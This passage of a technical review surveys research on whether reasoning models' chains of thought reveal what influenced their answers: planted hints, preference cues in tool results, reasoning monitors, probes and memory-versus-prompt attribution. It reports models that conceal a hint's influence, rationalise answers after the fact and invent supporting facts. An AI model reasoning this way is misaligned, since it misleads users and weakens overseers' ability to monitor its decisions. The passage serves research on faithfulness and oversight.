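Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on school mathematics problems after adding irrelevant sentences to them. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the influence was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, chaining simple deletion scores raised coverage from 26% to 44%. Chaining helped in 17 of 20 combinations of model and scoring method, but the best combination covered only 64%. They also deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores. The probability of the original response fell faster with chained scores, so these identified the influential sentences better.

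The weights of the arrows into a step must add up to 1, which leaves no weight for anything the model recalled from memory. The model remembered g = 9.8, but the table splits the weight for that step between the question and the height. As a result, 0.135 of the height's total influence passes through two steps that the height didn't supply. Adding a node for memory wouldn't be enough, because nobody can measure its weight by deleting a sentence.

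### Facts in both the prompt and memory

Suppose the prompt states that g = 9.8 m/s², and a researcher deletes that sentence to see whether the model still writes the value. The result depends on whether the model learned the value in training.

| Does the model know g? | Probability with the sentence | Probability without it | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 |
| Yes | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

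An irrelevant sentence could also score 0.02, so a low score can mean either that a sentence has no bearing on the step or that the model already knows its content. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention that this may surprise users. A system that discarded low-scoring sentences could lose the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested the problem by controlling what three models knew. They fine-tuned the models (8 to 32 billion parameters) on one set of cybersecurity documents and held back another. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they selected three relevant passages from each set, shuffled them and had GPT-4o join them into one text. They then scored the passages with ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley.

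The test of whether the scores could reveal the source used only questions that a model answered correctly without the text only after fine-tuning. It labelled low-scoring passages as already known to the model, since deleting a known passage should make little difference. At best, 52% of the labels were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. A different cut-off wouldn't have helped, because the scores also didn't rank unknown passages above known ones.

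The labels partly explain this result. They record which set a passage came from, not whether the model used it. If a held-back passage doesn't help with the question, it rightly gets a low score, but the test counts that as an error. The models may also have learned some of the held-back material in their original training.

The change in scores after fine-tuning is more direct evidence. The scores of the three methods that rely on the probability of the response shifted downwards once the model had learned the material. TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal activations, gave similar scores before and after, but it was no better at identifying the source. The ranking of the passages also changed, with agreement before and after fine-tuning between 0.34 and 0.56 for every method and model, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking.

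When a probability falls only from 0.95 to 0.93, the experiment shows that memory is enough to produce the fact. It can't show whether the model used memory or the prompt when both were available, so some researchers probe the model's activations.

### Planting a hint

A planted hint avoids much of this ambiguity, because it can point to an answer that the model wouldn't otherwise give. The researcher asks a question with and without the hint. If the answer changes to the hinted one, the researcher concludes that the hint influenced it and checks whether the chain mentions the hint. The usual measure is

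acknowledgement rate = chains that mention the hint ÷ all chains whose answer changed to the hinted one.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this design. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), it added features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, that changed models' answers without being mentioned in their chains. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity.

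Some answers can switch to the hinted option by chance. Suppose that adding any sentence to the prompt would change 6% of answers, spread evenly over the other three options. Then 2% of all answers would switch to the hinted option by accident, and there would be no influence from the hint to report in those chains of thought. Chance accounts for a smaller share of the switches when the hint is strong. In Young's tests, between 20% and 45% of answers changed to the hinted option, depending on the model.

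Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science, with six kinds of hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and wasn't clearly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint 74.8% of the time, almost twice as often as in Chen and colleagues' study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

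Faithfulness scores depend heavily on how faithfulness is defined. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 chains in different ways. One method searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor suggested" and passed the remaining chains to three judge models. The other used a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to decide whether each chain relied on the hint or only mentioned it.

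| Hint | Phrases, then three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer expected by the grading software | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | 82.6% | 69.7% |

A reasoning graph has a node for the hint if the chain mentions the professor, and an arrow from that node towards the answer only if the chain relies on the professor. For 883 of the 2,034 chains influenced by an expert's opinion, the phrase-based method counted the hint as acknowledged and Claude did not. The opposite happened in two chains. The choice of method also moved Qwen3.5-27B from first place to seventh, so acknowledgement rates from different studies are hard to compare.

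A graph drawn only from the final answer shown to the user would miss most of the hints. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

### Hints that arrive through tools

Models that act as agents also receive information from emails, files and web pages opened with tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) placed cues about a user's preferences either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Each cue was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. In one scenario, the model advises on a county board's vote about resettling refugees, and the cue reveals whether the user is liberal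 or conservative.

The researchers tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They counted how often an answer matched the preference, and how often the chain of a matching answer recorded a decision to tailor it. From these they calculated

unrecorded adoption = share of answers that match × (1 − share of those whose chains record the decision).

If half the answers match and 30% of their chains record the decision, the rate of unrecorded adoption is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool result than from a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between tool results and user messages ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it.

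Some matches may be coincidences. Each scenario appears with each of two opposing preferences, so a model that ignored the cue and always took the same side would match half the time. In the experiment, between 43% and 58% of answers matched. Gema and colleagues reduce the problem by including only cases in which the model took no firm side without the cue. But if cues from tools had less influence, more of the matches would be coincidences, and fewer chains of thought would have a decision based on the cue to record.

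A monitor can use a model's internals as well as its chain of thought. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared models that write out their reasoning with models that keep some or all of it in their activations. How well a monitor detected the use of a hint depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was in words.

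### Omission and incompleteness

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain shouldn't be called unfaithful merely because it leaves out a hint. A network carries out many computations in parallel, and a short text can't describe them all, so the chain may be incomplete without misrepresenting what it does describe. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. At least 80% of the chains influenced by a hint didn't mention it. They then tested those chains in two other ways.

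In one test, the researchers replaced the whole chain with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the smallest model's answer changed in roughly 20–40% of cases. In the other test, they trained the model to forget one step of the chain and then asked for the answer without a chain. At least half of the smallest model's chains that they could examine had a step that changed the answer when the model was trained to forget it. The rates for Gemma, another model, were lower.

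Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses to each question. If n responses switch to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, faithful@16 reached almost 0.9 for Gemma but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. With the other hints, an answer in the metadata or black squares marking an option, extra samples made hardly any difference. Zaman and Srivastava interpret a rising curve as a sign of incompleteness and a flat one as a sign of genuine unfaithfulness.

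But the curve rises whenever some chains mention the hint and others don't, whatever the reason. If each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 chains would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. A user normally sees only one response, and if its chain omits the hint, a mention in another sample's chain doesn't help them.

Their best evidence comes from mixing prompts and chains. They took the chain written with the hint, which didn't mention it, and the chain written without it, and measured the probability of the hinted answer in different combinations. Suppose the results are as follows:

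| Prompt | Chain | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | Written without the hint | 0.05 |
| Hint | Written without the hint | 0.30 |
| No hint | Written with the hint | 0.45 |

The direct effect of the hint is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, and the indirect effect, which passes through the chain of thought, is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for every model and set of questions. Direct effects were generally larger for hints in the metadata, and indirect effects were generally larger for the black squares.

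These results show that chains which omit a hint can still help produce the answer, but not that they give the real reason for it. A chain that argues for the hinted option will make that option more likely even if the model constructed the argument to fit the hint. Whether the omission is harmless depends on what the model writes in place of the hint. If it writes a false fact that it wouldn't have written without the hint, a reader will be misled about where the answer came from.

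### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

The wording of an ordinary question can influence a model, just as an artificial planted hint can. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where answering yes to both or no to both is a contradiction.

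In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it answered no in 198 of 200 responses. In the example chain, it reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it still answered no in 126 of 200 responses. In the example chain for that question, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Neither chain refers to the order of the names.

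The researchers tested 15 leading models of the time on 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if three conditions held:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question it did worse on was one where this bias favoured the wrong answer.

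The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. When the researchers collected more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, on average 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the conditions.

Models also gave different facts depending on the question, such as different release dates for the same film. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording might instead affect which date the model recalls, and that the model might then actually use that date to reach its answer. They favour rationalisation because the changes were systematic and because probes could partly detect the bias before the reasoning began. The probe results are suggestive, but a model can be biased towards "yes" and still recall a different date for some other reason.

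### A hint without a node

Suppose the falling-object prompt also includes the sentence "A professor thinks the answer is 14 m/s", and the model writes:

1. The acceleration due to gravity is g = 9.8 m/s².
2. For an object that falls from rest, v² = gh.
3. So v² = 9.8 × 20 = 196.
4. So v = 14 m/s.

Without the hint, the model would have written v² = 2gh and answered 19.8 m/s. An annotator following Lee and colleagues' scheme would label the wrong formula a Fact, and a reader would conclude that the model had misremembered it. The professor's opinion would have a node but no outgoing arrow, just like the mass, which really was irrelevant to the answer. In a graph that leaves out the prompt, the hint wouldn't appear at all.

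Deleting the hint can reveal the missing arrow. Suppose the model writes v² = gh with a probability of 0.60 when the hint is present and 0.02 when it isn't. The hint's leave-one-out score for that step is then ln(0.60/0.02), or 3.40. Its score for the last line may be close to zero, because v² = 196 already determines the answer. A researcher who tested only the answer, with the rest of the chain in place, would miss the influence. It is worth scoring every prompt sentence against every step and looking for high scores where the text shows no link.

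This works only if the influence comes from something the researcher can delete. In the question about the river and the salt flat, the order of the names affected the answer, but the question makes no sense without both names. Arcuschin and colleagues could detect the effect only by asking the question again with the names swapped.

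## Telling recalled facts from facts read in the prompt

When a model also has a fact in memory, deleting the sentence that states it from the prompt reveals little about which source the model used. Some researchers therefore give the model questions that it can answer only from memory or only from the prompt, and look for signs that distinguish the two cases.

### Passages that leave only one source

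Brink and colleagues built such examples automatically from a sample of 20,000 Wikipedia pages. Their method, AttriWiki, has GPT-4o-mini pick up to three names, such as those of people or places, from a passage. It then tests the model under study on each name with three different prompts, without the passage, and counts the name as known if the model produces it at least once. GPT-4o-mini then edits the passage and adds an unfinished sentence that calls for the name, such as "The town is called".

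| Does the model know the name? | Edit to the passage | Remaining source |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | AttriWiki removes every mention of the name | Memory |
| No | AttriWiki keeps the name and removes a different one | Passage |

Removing a different name in the second case leaves gaps in both kinds of passage, so the gaps don't reveal the source. The method isn't perfect, because a model may know a name but fail all three tests, in which case it could get the name from either memory or the prompt.

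The researchers made between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations as it completed the sentence, and trained probes to predict the source. One probe used only the last layer. A better one first took a weighted average of all the layers:

h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L

P(memory) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h₁ to h_L are the activations in the L layers. Training sets the layer weights α, which add up to 1, as well as w and b. A third probe replaced the second formula with a small neural network. The table gives the macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for memory and passage examples.

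| Classifier | First token of the completion | Last token of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.84 | 0.85–0.90 |
| All layers, linear | 0.91–0.92 | 0.94–0.96 |
| All layers, neural network | 0.92–0.93 | 0.95–0.96 |

Classifiers that used only the passage's text scored 0.65–0.67. They did better than guessing because passages about well-known facts use somewhat different words from passages about obscure ones. Wording may therefore explain some of the probes' success, but the activations clearly hold more information about the source than the text does.

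### What the probe detects

In memory examples, the model has memorized the name and the passage doesn't contain it, while in passage examples, the passage contains the name and the model hasn't memorized it. A probe could therefore score well by detecting whether the model has memorized the name or whether the passage contains it, even if it detected nothing about how the model produced the name.

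Brink and colleagues applied the linear probe to two other sets of questions without retraining it. One set had passages containing facts that the model didn't know, and the other had no passages at all. The probe identified the source correctly at least 92% of the time. But a probe that only checked whether there was a passage would have been right every time, so the researchers ran further tests with facts that the model knew:

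- When they paired the question with an unrelated passage, the probe attributed 92% of answers to memory, so it wasn't just detecting the presence of a passage.
- When the passage did answer the question, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage, so it wasn't just detecting that the model knew the fact.
- When an unrelated passage happened to contain the words of the answer, the linear probe's score fell to 0.724. The neural network's fell to 0.541, close to guessing.

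The fall in the last test suggests that the probes partly detect whether the name appears in the text. But memory may not have been the only source in that test. Reading a name in an unrelated passage may make a model more likely to write it, in which case the prompt also contributed.

The source is also correlated with accuracy. When the model knew the fact and the passage was irrelevant, answers that the probe attributed to the passage were up to about 70% more likely to be wrong than those it attributed to memory. When the model had to rely on the passage, answers attributed to memory were about 30% more likely to be wrong than those attributed to the passage. Using the wrong source may not cause the errors, since a difficult question could lead to both. Many answers attributed to the intended source were also wrong.

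### Why conflicting facts are a poor test

Earlier studies put a false statement in the prompt and labeled the source of the answer as the prompt or memory, depending on which it matched. These labels show only which source the answer followed when the two conflicted. A probe trained on them may learn to detect signs of the conflict itself, such as the model's internal response to a contradiction, and these signs are absent when the two sources agree.

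Whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory also depends on the task. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a document that names the wrong director for a film. The document's answer is appropriate if the user asks for an answer based on the document, and the remembered one is appropriate if the user asks what the model knows. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), earlier work found that attention heads which seemed to promote memory or context could switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changed slightly.

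Brink and colleagues also tested their linear probe on conflicting facts, which its training had not included. It scored 0.77–0.81, while an earlier probe designed for such conflicts scored 0.64–0.76. Both did worse than the AttriWiki probe did on examples with a single source.

### Asking the model where its answer came from

A user could ask the model whether a fact came from memory or from the prompt. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) used the key-value cache to investigate what determines the model's answer.

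When a transformer processes a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model stores in a cache. The model uses the keys to determine how much attention later tokens give each earlier token, and the values supply the information that later tokens receive. A token's entries depend on the text before it, so the question "What is the capital of France?" produces different entries after different documents. Normally the whole cache is computed from the same text, but the researchers inserted entries computed from a different one.

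They gave four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a question about a fact that the models could recall. The instructions were to follow a relevant document even if it was wrong, and otherwise to answer from memory. After the answer, they asked whether it had come from "context" or "knowledge". These are the expected results:

| Document | Answer | Reported source |
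|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | context |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | context |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | knowledge |
| "Snow melted slowly on the hills." | Paris | knowledge |

Afendulev and colleagues considered three hypotheses about how a model produces the report:

- It rereads the document and checks whether the answer is there.
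- It compares the answer with what it knows.
- It uses a trace left in the cache while it was answering.

To test for rereading, researchers waited until the model had answered, then deleted the document's entries from the cache or replaced them with another document's. None of the four models changed any of its reports, even though the models could quote the replacement document when asked.

They then left the document unchanged and replaced the cache entries for the question and answer with those from a run that had the same question and answer but a different document. For example, a model that had read about snow and answered "Paris" received the entries from a run in which the document stated that Paris was the capital. It now reported "context", although its own document was still about snow. The report followed the transplanted entries in every case where the original runs had given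 the expected answers and reports, and in 97.2–100% of such cases with longer passages from Wikipedia.

The document and the answer's wording were the same before and after the transplant, so neither rereading nor a comparison with knowledge can fully explain the reports. The results support the trace hypothesis, although the other two processes could still contribute.

The researchers also changed the reports by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal numbers. For each layer, they averaged the difference between the values left after supporting documents and those left after irrelevant ones. Calling this difference d, they changed the stored values V to

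V′ = V + αd or V′ = V − αd,

where α sets the strength. Adding d pushes the report towards "context", and subtracting it pushes the report towards "knowledge". At α = 3, this reversed 98.9–100% of reports in the two smaller models. Random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

The pattern that controls the report can also influence which source the model uses, if the steering is applied while the model is still answering. When the instructions favoured the document and the steering favoured memory, 71% of OLMo-3-7B's answers and 51% of Qwen3-8B's switched to the remembered fact. When both were reversed, 85% and 73% switched to the document. Random changes had much less effect, though they switched 24% of OLMo's answers towards the document.

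Afendulev and colleagues state that their results don't establish whether source reports are accurate in general. The trace could record that the document contained the answer, that the model used the document, or both. They also excluded runs with unexpected reports, which removed many of the cases in which a report might have been wrong. When the document correctly names Paris as the capital of France, they expect the model to report "context", but a model that already knows the capital may have recalled it from memory.

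### Reasoning about invented people and places

Memory can also affect how well a model reasons about a document that contains everything it needs. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about the introduction of each of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects. They also made ten versions of each introduction with invented names, numbers and dates. Rules kept the content consistent so that, for example, the numbers of dead and injured still added up to the total. The questions required the same operations as before, but the models couldn't have learned the new facts in training.

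All nine models did worse on the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The largest fall for any type of question was 15.7 points, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on questions that called for inference rather than arithmetic or dates. The models also did worse on questions whose answers were stated in the text, significantly so in six cases.

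The models might have been recalling the answers about the real subjects without doing the reasoning. To test this, Tighidet and colleagues checked how often a model's wrong answer about an invented subject was the right answer about the real one. This happened in only 1.0–3.2% of failures on reasoning questions, so they conclude that direct recall is not the main cause.

However, this doesn't rule out direct recall on the original articles. The model may remember the answer if the article is about the Apollo programme, for example. When every name and date is invented, nothing triggers that memory, so the model has to work out the answer and may make an unrelated mistake. Strange names may also make a text harder to follow, which could explain some of the difference.

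The models still depended on memory when they wrote a chain of thought. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which reasons before answering, scored 15.0 points higher than the Instruct version on reasoning questions about the real articles, but only 12.6 points higher on the invented ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B did worse on the invented articles than on the real ones at low, medium and high reasoning effort. A reader could draw the same arrows for a real article and its invented counterpart, and so miss any contribution from memory.

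### Premises that contradict stored knowledge

Recalled facts don't help a model with the invented articles, but they can lead it to the wrong answer in a logic problem that starts from false premises. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models six sets of reasoning problems and told them to use only the premises. The models' accuracy averaged 72% when the conclusion agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it contradicted common knowledge.

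The gap was largest, at 27 points, on syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises. The two reasoning models in the study, o3-mini and a version of DeepSeek-R1, had almost no gap on these, but each lost about 15 points on a set of longer logic problems called FOLIO. Reasoning at length may help a model answer from the prompt rather than from recalled facts. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) tested this with prompts that reversed the real order of sizes, for instance by making trucks larger than windmills. When a model answered without reasoning, its answers about items that weren't next to each other in the order matched the prompt less often than random guesses would.

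Joishy and colleagues halved the 14-point gap by first asking the model whether the conclusion was believable, then giving it the logic problem in a separate prompt. Putting both requests in the same prompt brought no improvement.

To explain the gap, they sorted the sentences of the chains into Bogdan and colleagues' categories and measured their importance by resampling. They report that fact retrieval and uncertainty dominated the reasoning without the extra question, and suggest that recalled facts had sidetracked the models. Their appendix, however, ranks planning alongside fact retrieval. The fact-retrieval label also covers details of the problem, and in the two chains they print in full, all six sentences labeled fact retrieval repeat or interpret the prompt.

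Those two chains suggest a less visible influence from memory. Both problems have the following form, with different words for X and Y:

- If all X are Y, then all aircraft are planes.
- Some aircraft are not planes.
- Are there any X that aren't Y?

The answer is yes whatever X and Y stand for, because the second line rules out that all X are Y. A small DeepSeek model correctly answered yes when X was "vehicles" and Y was "cars". When the researchers swapped the two words, it answered no, which is true of real cars but doesn't follow from the premises. The reason given in the chain for the wrong answer is that the premises don't settle the question, and the chain doesn't include the fact that all cars are vehicles. A graph of this chain would have no node for that fact, although the model's memory of it probably influenced the answer.

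### Chains that barely change when the answer flips

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared the chains of thought that models write when they accept a false document with those they write when they reject one. The study asked eight models 200 factual questions. In one condition, the model answered first and then received the document as a source the user had found. In another, the prompt told the model to answer from its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

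In 71 cases on the more obscure questions, a model followed the document in one condition and rejected it in the other. Jeripity Venkata measured how similar the two chains were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. The average was 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the answer stayed the same and 0.140 for chains about different questions. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 considered a document that called the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki a politician. Both chains mentioned a comet he had helped discover and his guitar teaching, but only one accepted that he might be a politician.

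Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of such a chain shows what the model knows and little about why it decided as it did. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the study removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the chains, and those phrases are where a model would name its source. Two chains about the same astronomer will also share facts whether or not they accurately reflect how the model decided.

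The pattern also didn't hold for GPT-4o, whose chains changed noticeably when its answer flipped, and there were only 3 to 13 pairs for each of the other models. Three of the models also exposed their internal reasoning, which changed more than the explanation shown to the user when the answer flipped (a similarity of 0.709 compared with 0.787). Most of that difference came from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

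A chain of thought sometimes attributes a fact to the wrong source. Jeripity Venkata searched 2,763 responses that had followed the document for signs that the model presented the document's claim as its own knowledge. The search flagged from 3.6% of responses for DeepSeek R1 to 15.2% for Llama 4 Maverick, though about 40% of the matches were false alarms. In one response, Llama invented a video game called "Load" that supported the document's claim.

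In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models documents that argued for wrong answers to questions the models could reliably answer on their own. Only about a third of the responses pointed out the conflict between the document and the model's memory. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted it more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user, while Claude did the opposite. In more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet, all five distinguished the document's claims from their own additions less clearly in the reasoning than in the final response. Explicit statements in a chain of thought are therefore an unreliable guide to where its facts came from.

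### From short answers to the steps of a chain

None of these studies tests where individual steps in a long chain of thought come from. AttriWiki covers one name in a short completion and excludes numbers and dates, so it couldn't include the line g = 9.8. Brink and colleagues acknowledge that their probe works less well when there is no clear name to examine. The cache experiments also used short answers, with the Qwen models' thinking mode switched off.

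*From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by having a model write missing facts as separate items. The model receives a question and an incomplete set of facts, then proposes additions. A second model, kept fixed during training, answers the question with and without these additions so the researchers can measure their effect. A judge model rated over 80% of the additions as useful facts that could not be derived from the original set. Ying and colleagues conclude that these facts came from memory because they could not be derived from the set. Lee and colleagues use the same process of elimination for their Fact label, but a lucky guess could also receive this rating. The model was also trained to list missing facts, so the results may not apply to ordinary chains of thought.

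Long chains add another difficulty, because a model can copy a fact from the prompt into an early step and then use either copy later. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) separates the two by having the model write its reasoning from one version of the evidence, then giving it another version when it answers. Suppose an object is dropped from 20 m on an invented planet. The prompt gives g as 7.3 m/s² while the model writes its chain, and 8.1 m/s² when it answers. A final speed of 17.1 m/s matches the value in the chain, and 18.0 m/s matches the value in the new prompt. But this method also creates a conflict, so it shows which copy the model uses when the two differ, not which it uses when they match.

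### What a mixed source would mean

A step may combine items from different sources. In the line v² = 2 × 9.8 × 20, for example, the height (20) comes from the prompt, while g (9.8) may come from memory. A graph can show this with one arrow per item, if researchers can trace the items separately.

"Mixed" is harder to define when the prompt and the model's memory both supply the same item. In the earlier example, the model wrote g = 9.8 with a probability of 0.95 when the prompt stated the value. When the prompt didn't state it, the probability was 0.93 if the model had learned the value and 0.05 if it hadn't.

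The prompt therefore raises the probability by 0.90 if the model hasn't learned g and by 0.02 if it has. Averaging these gives the prompt a Shapley value of 0.46. Memory raises the probability by 0.88 if the statement isn't in the prompt and by nothing if it is, so its Shapley value is 0.44. When both sources are available, the probabilities would be the same whether the model copied the value, recalled it or did both. The similar Shapley values therefore don't show that the answer came about equally from the prompt and memory.

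A probe also doesn't establish whether the model recalled a fact or read it in the prompt. Brink and colleagues trained theirs on examples meant to have only one source, so an output of 0.6 for memory means that the probe rates memory as the slightly more likely source, not that memory supplied 60% of the fact. When the model also knew the fact, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. This figure is a share of answers, not a measure of how much the passage contributed to each one, and there was no independent record of the sources to check it against.

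A more direct test would be to block copying and recall separately inside the network while both sources were available. If blocking copying changed the step and blocking recall didn't, the model probably relied on the prompt. If neither changed it, as with the two calculations that could each replace the other, the researcher would have to block both at once to see whether they mattered.

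## When memory supplies the answer instead of the written steps

Memory can supply more of a chain of thought than single facts such as g = 9.8. If the falling-object problem was in a textbook in the model's training data, the model may have memorized the answer or the whole worked solution. Changing the height from 20 m to 23 m would help show whether the model is recalling either of these or calculating the answer.

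| What the model remembers | Example | If the height becomes 23 m |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | g = 9.8 m/s² | The fact still holds, and the answer becomes 21.2 m/s |
| An answer | "19.8 m/s" for this question | The model may still answer 19.8 m/s |
| A line of reasoning | The four steps of the textbook solution | The model may still write v² = 392 |

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as reproducing text almost exactly as the model saw it before, which typically works only if the wording changes little. A model that gives the value of g however the question is phrased has recalled a fact without memorising it in this sense. In a reasoning graph, memorised reasoning looks the same as reasoning the model worked out for itself, because both appear as a series of steps joined by arrows.

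### A wrong answer planted in memory

In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether remembered answers compete with the written reasoning. They used questions that each model could answer correctly, and intervened in two ways.

- **The reasoning:** they added a misleading cue to the model's finished chain, such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is 'B'", and let the model continue.
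- **The memory:** they fine-tuned the model to give a particular wrong answer to the question without reasoning, then had it write a new chain and answer.

The table shows how often each intervention produced the intended wrong answer on 400 open-ended questions. In the last two columns, the cue pointed to a different wrong answer from the planted one.

| Model | Cue only | Planted answer only | Both, same answer | Both, followed cue | Both, followed memory |
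|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 56.3% | 32.0% | 65.2% | 45.8% | 18.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 29.2% | 77.2% | 12.1% | 55.2% |
| Phi4-mini | 35.2% | 9.5% | 43.1% | 34.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.9% | 14.5% | 34.0% | 27.7% | 9.3% |

Both interventions changed some of every model's answers, so the answers depended on both the text of the chain and the model's memory. The fine-tuned models gave the planted answer much more often when they didn't reason first, at least 87.5% of the time in every subject on multiple-choice questions. These questions differed from the ones answered with a chain, but the gap is large enough to suggest that writing a chain often overrides a remembered answer.

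The cue tests the chain less directly, because an expert's opinion is new evidence rather than a step the model derived. A model that follows the cue may be deferring to the expert. Wang and colleagues interpret resistance to the cue as a sign that the model relies on its reasoning, but a model that ignored its chain and answered from memory would also resist the cue.

Both interventions had less effect on mathematics and logic than on other subjects, and less effect on larger models. They also had less effect on models that Wang and colleagues class as trained by reinforcement learning than on distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's output. But the two groups come from different model families, so the training method may not be the cause.

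Which source the model follows also depends on the type of question. R1-Qwen-7B mostly followed memory on the open-ended questions. On multiple-choice questions about mathematics and logic, it followed the cue 76.2% of the time and the planted answer only 5.9% of the time.

### Chains that argue for the planted answer

The fine-tuned models often wrote a chain that supported the planted answer. One question was where in the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, the Krebs cycle takes place. R1-Qwen-7B originally gave the correct answer, the matrix. After fine-tuning, its chain placed most of the cycle's steps in the space between the two membranes, and it chose that option. Wang and colleagues call this post-hoc explanation and found it more often in distilled models and in smaller ones.

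The fine-tuning may instead have changed what the model recalls about the Krebs cycle, and the model may then have used this false fact to reach its answer. In that case, the chain would accurately show where the answer came from.

The researchers asked the model for its answer after each step. In their examples where the final answer came from memory, the planted answer led throughout. It also started strongly in the examples where the final answer came from reasoning, but weakened over later steps. An early lead makes it more likely that the written steps are a post-hoc explanation, though it doesn't show that the later steps had no effect.

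When a chain of thought contains a false claim, the claim may have led the model to its answer, or the model may have remembered the answer and written the claim to fit it. A graph drawn from the text can't show which happened, because it has no node at the start of the chain for a remembered answer.

### Unlearning answers during training

Remembered answers can also interfere with training. In a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to each question. The training software rewards each response and calculates

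advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes responses with a high advantage more likely. This advantage is different from Du and colleagues' advantage, which measures a step's effect on the answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and four of eight responses reach the right answer by working it out. Those four each have an advantage of 1. If two of the other four instead recall the answer and add an argument to fit it, all six right responses have an advantage of about 0.58. Training then reinforces recall as much as reasoning, and reinforces each worked-out response less than before.

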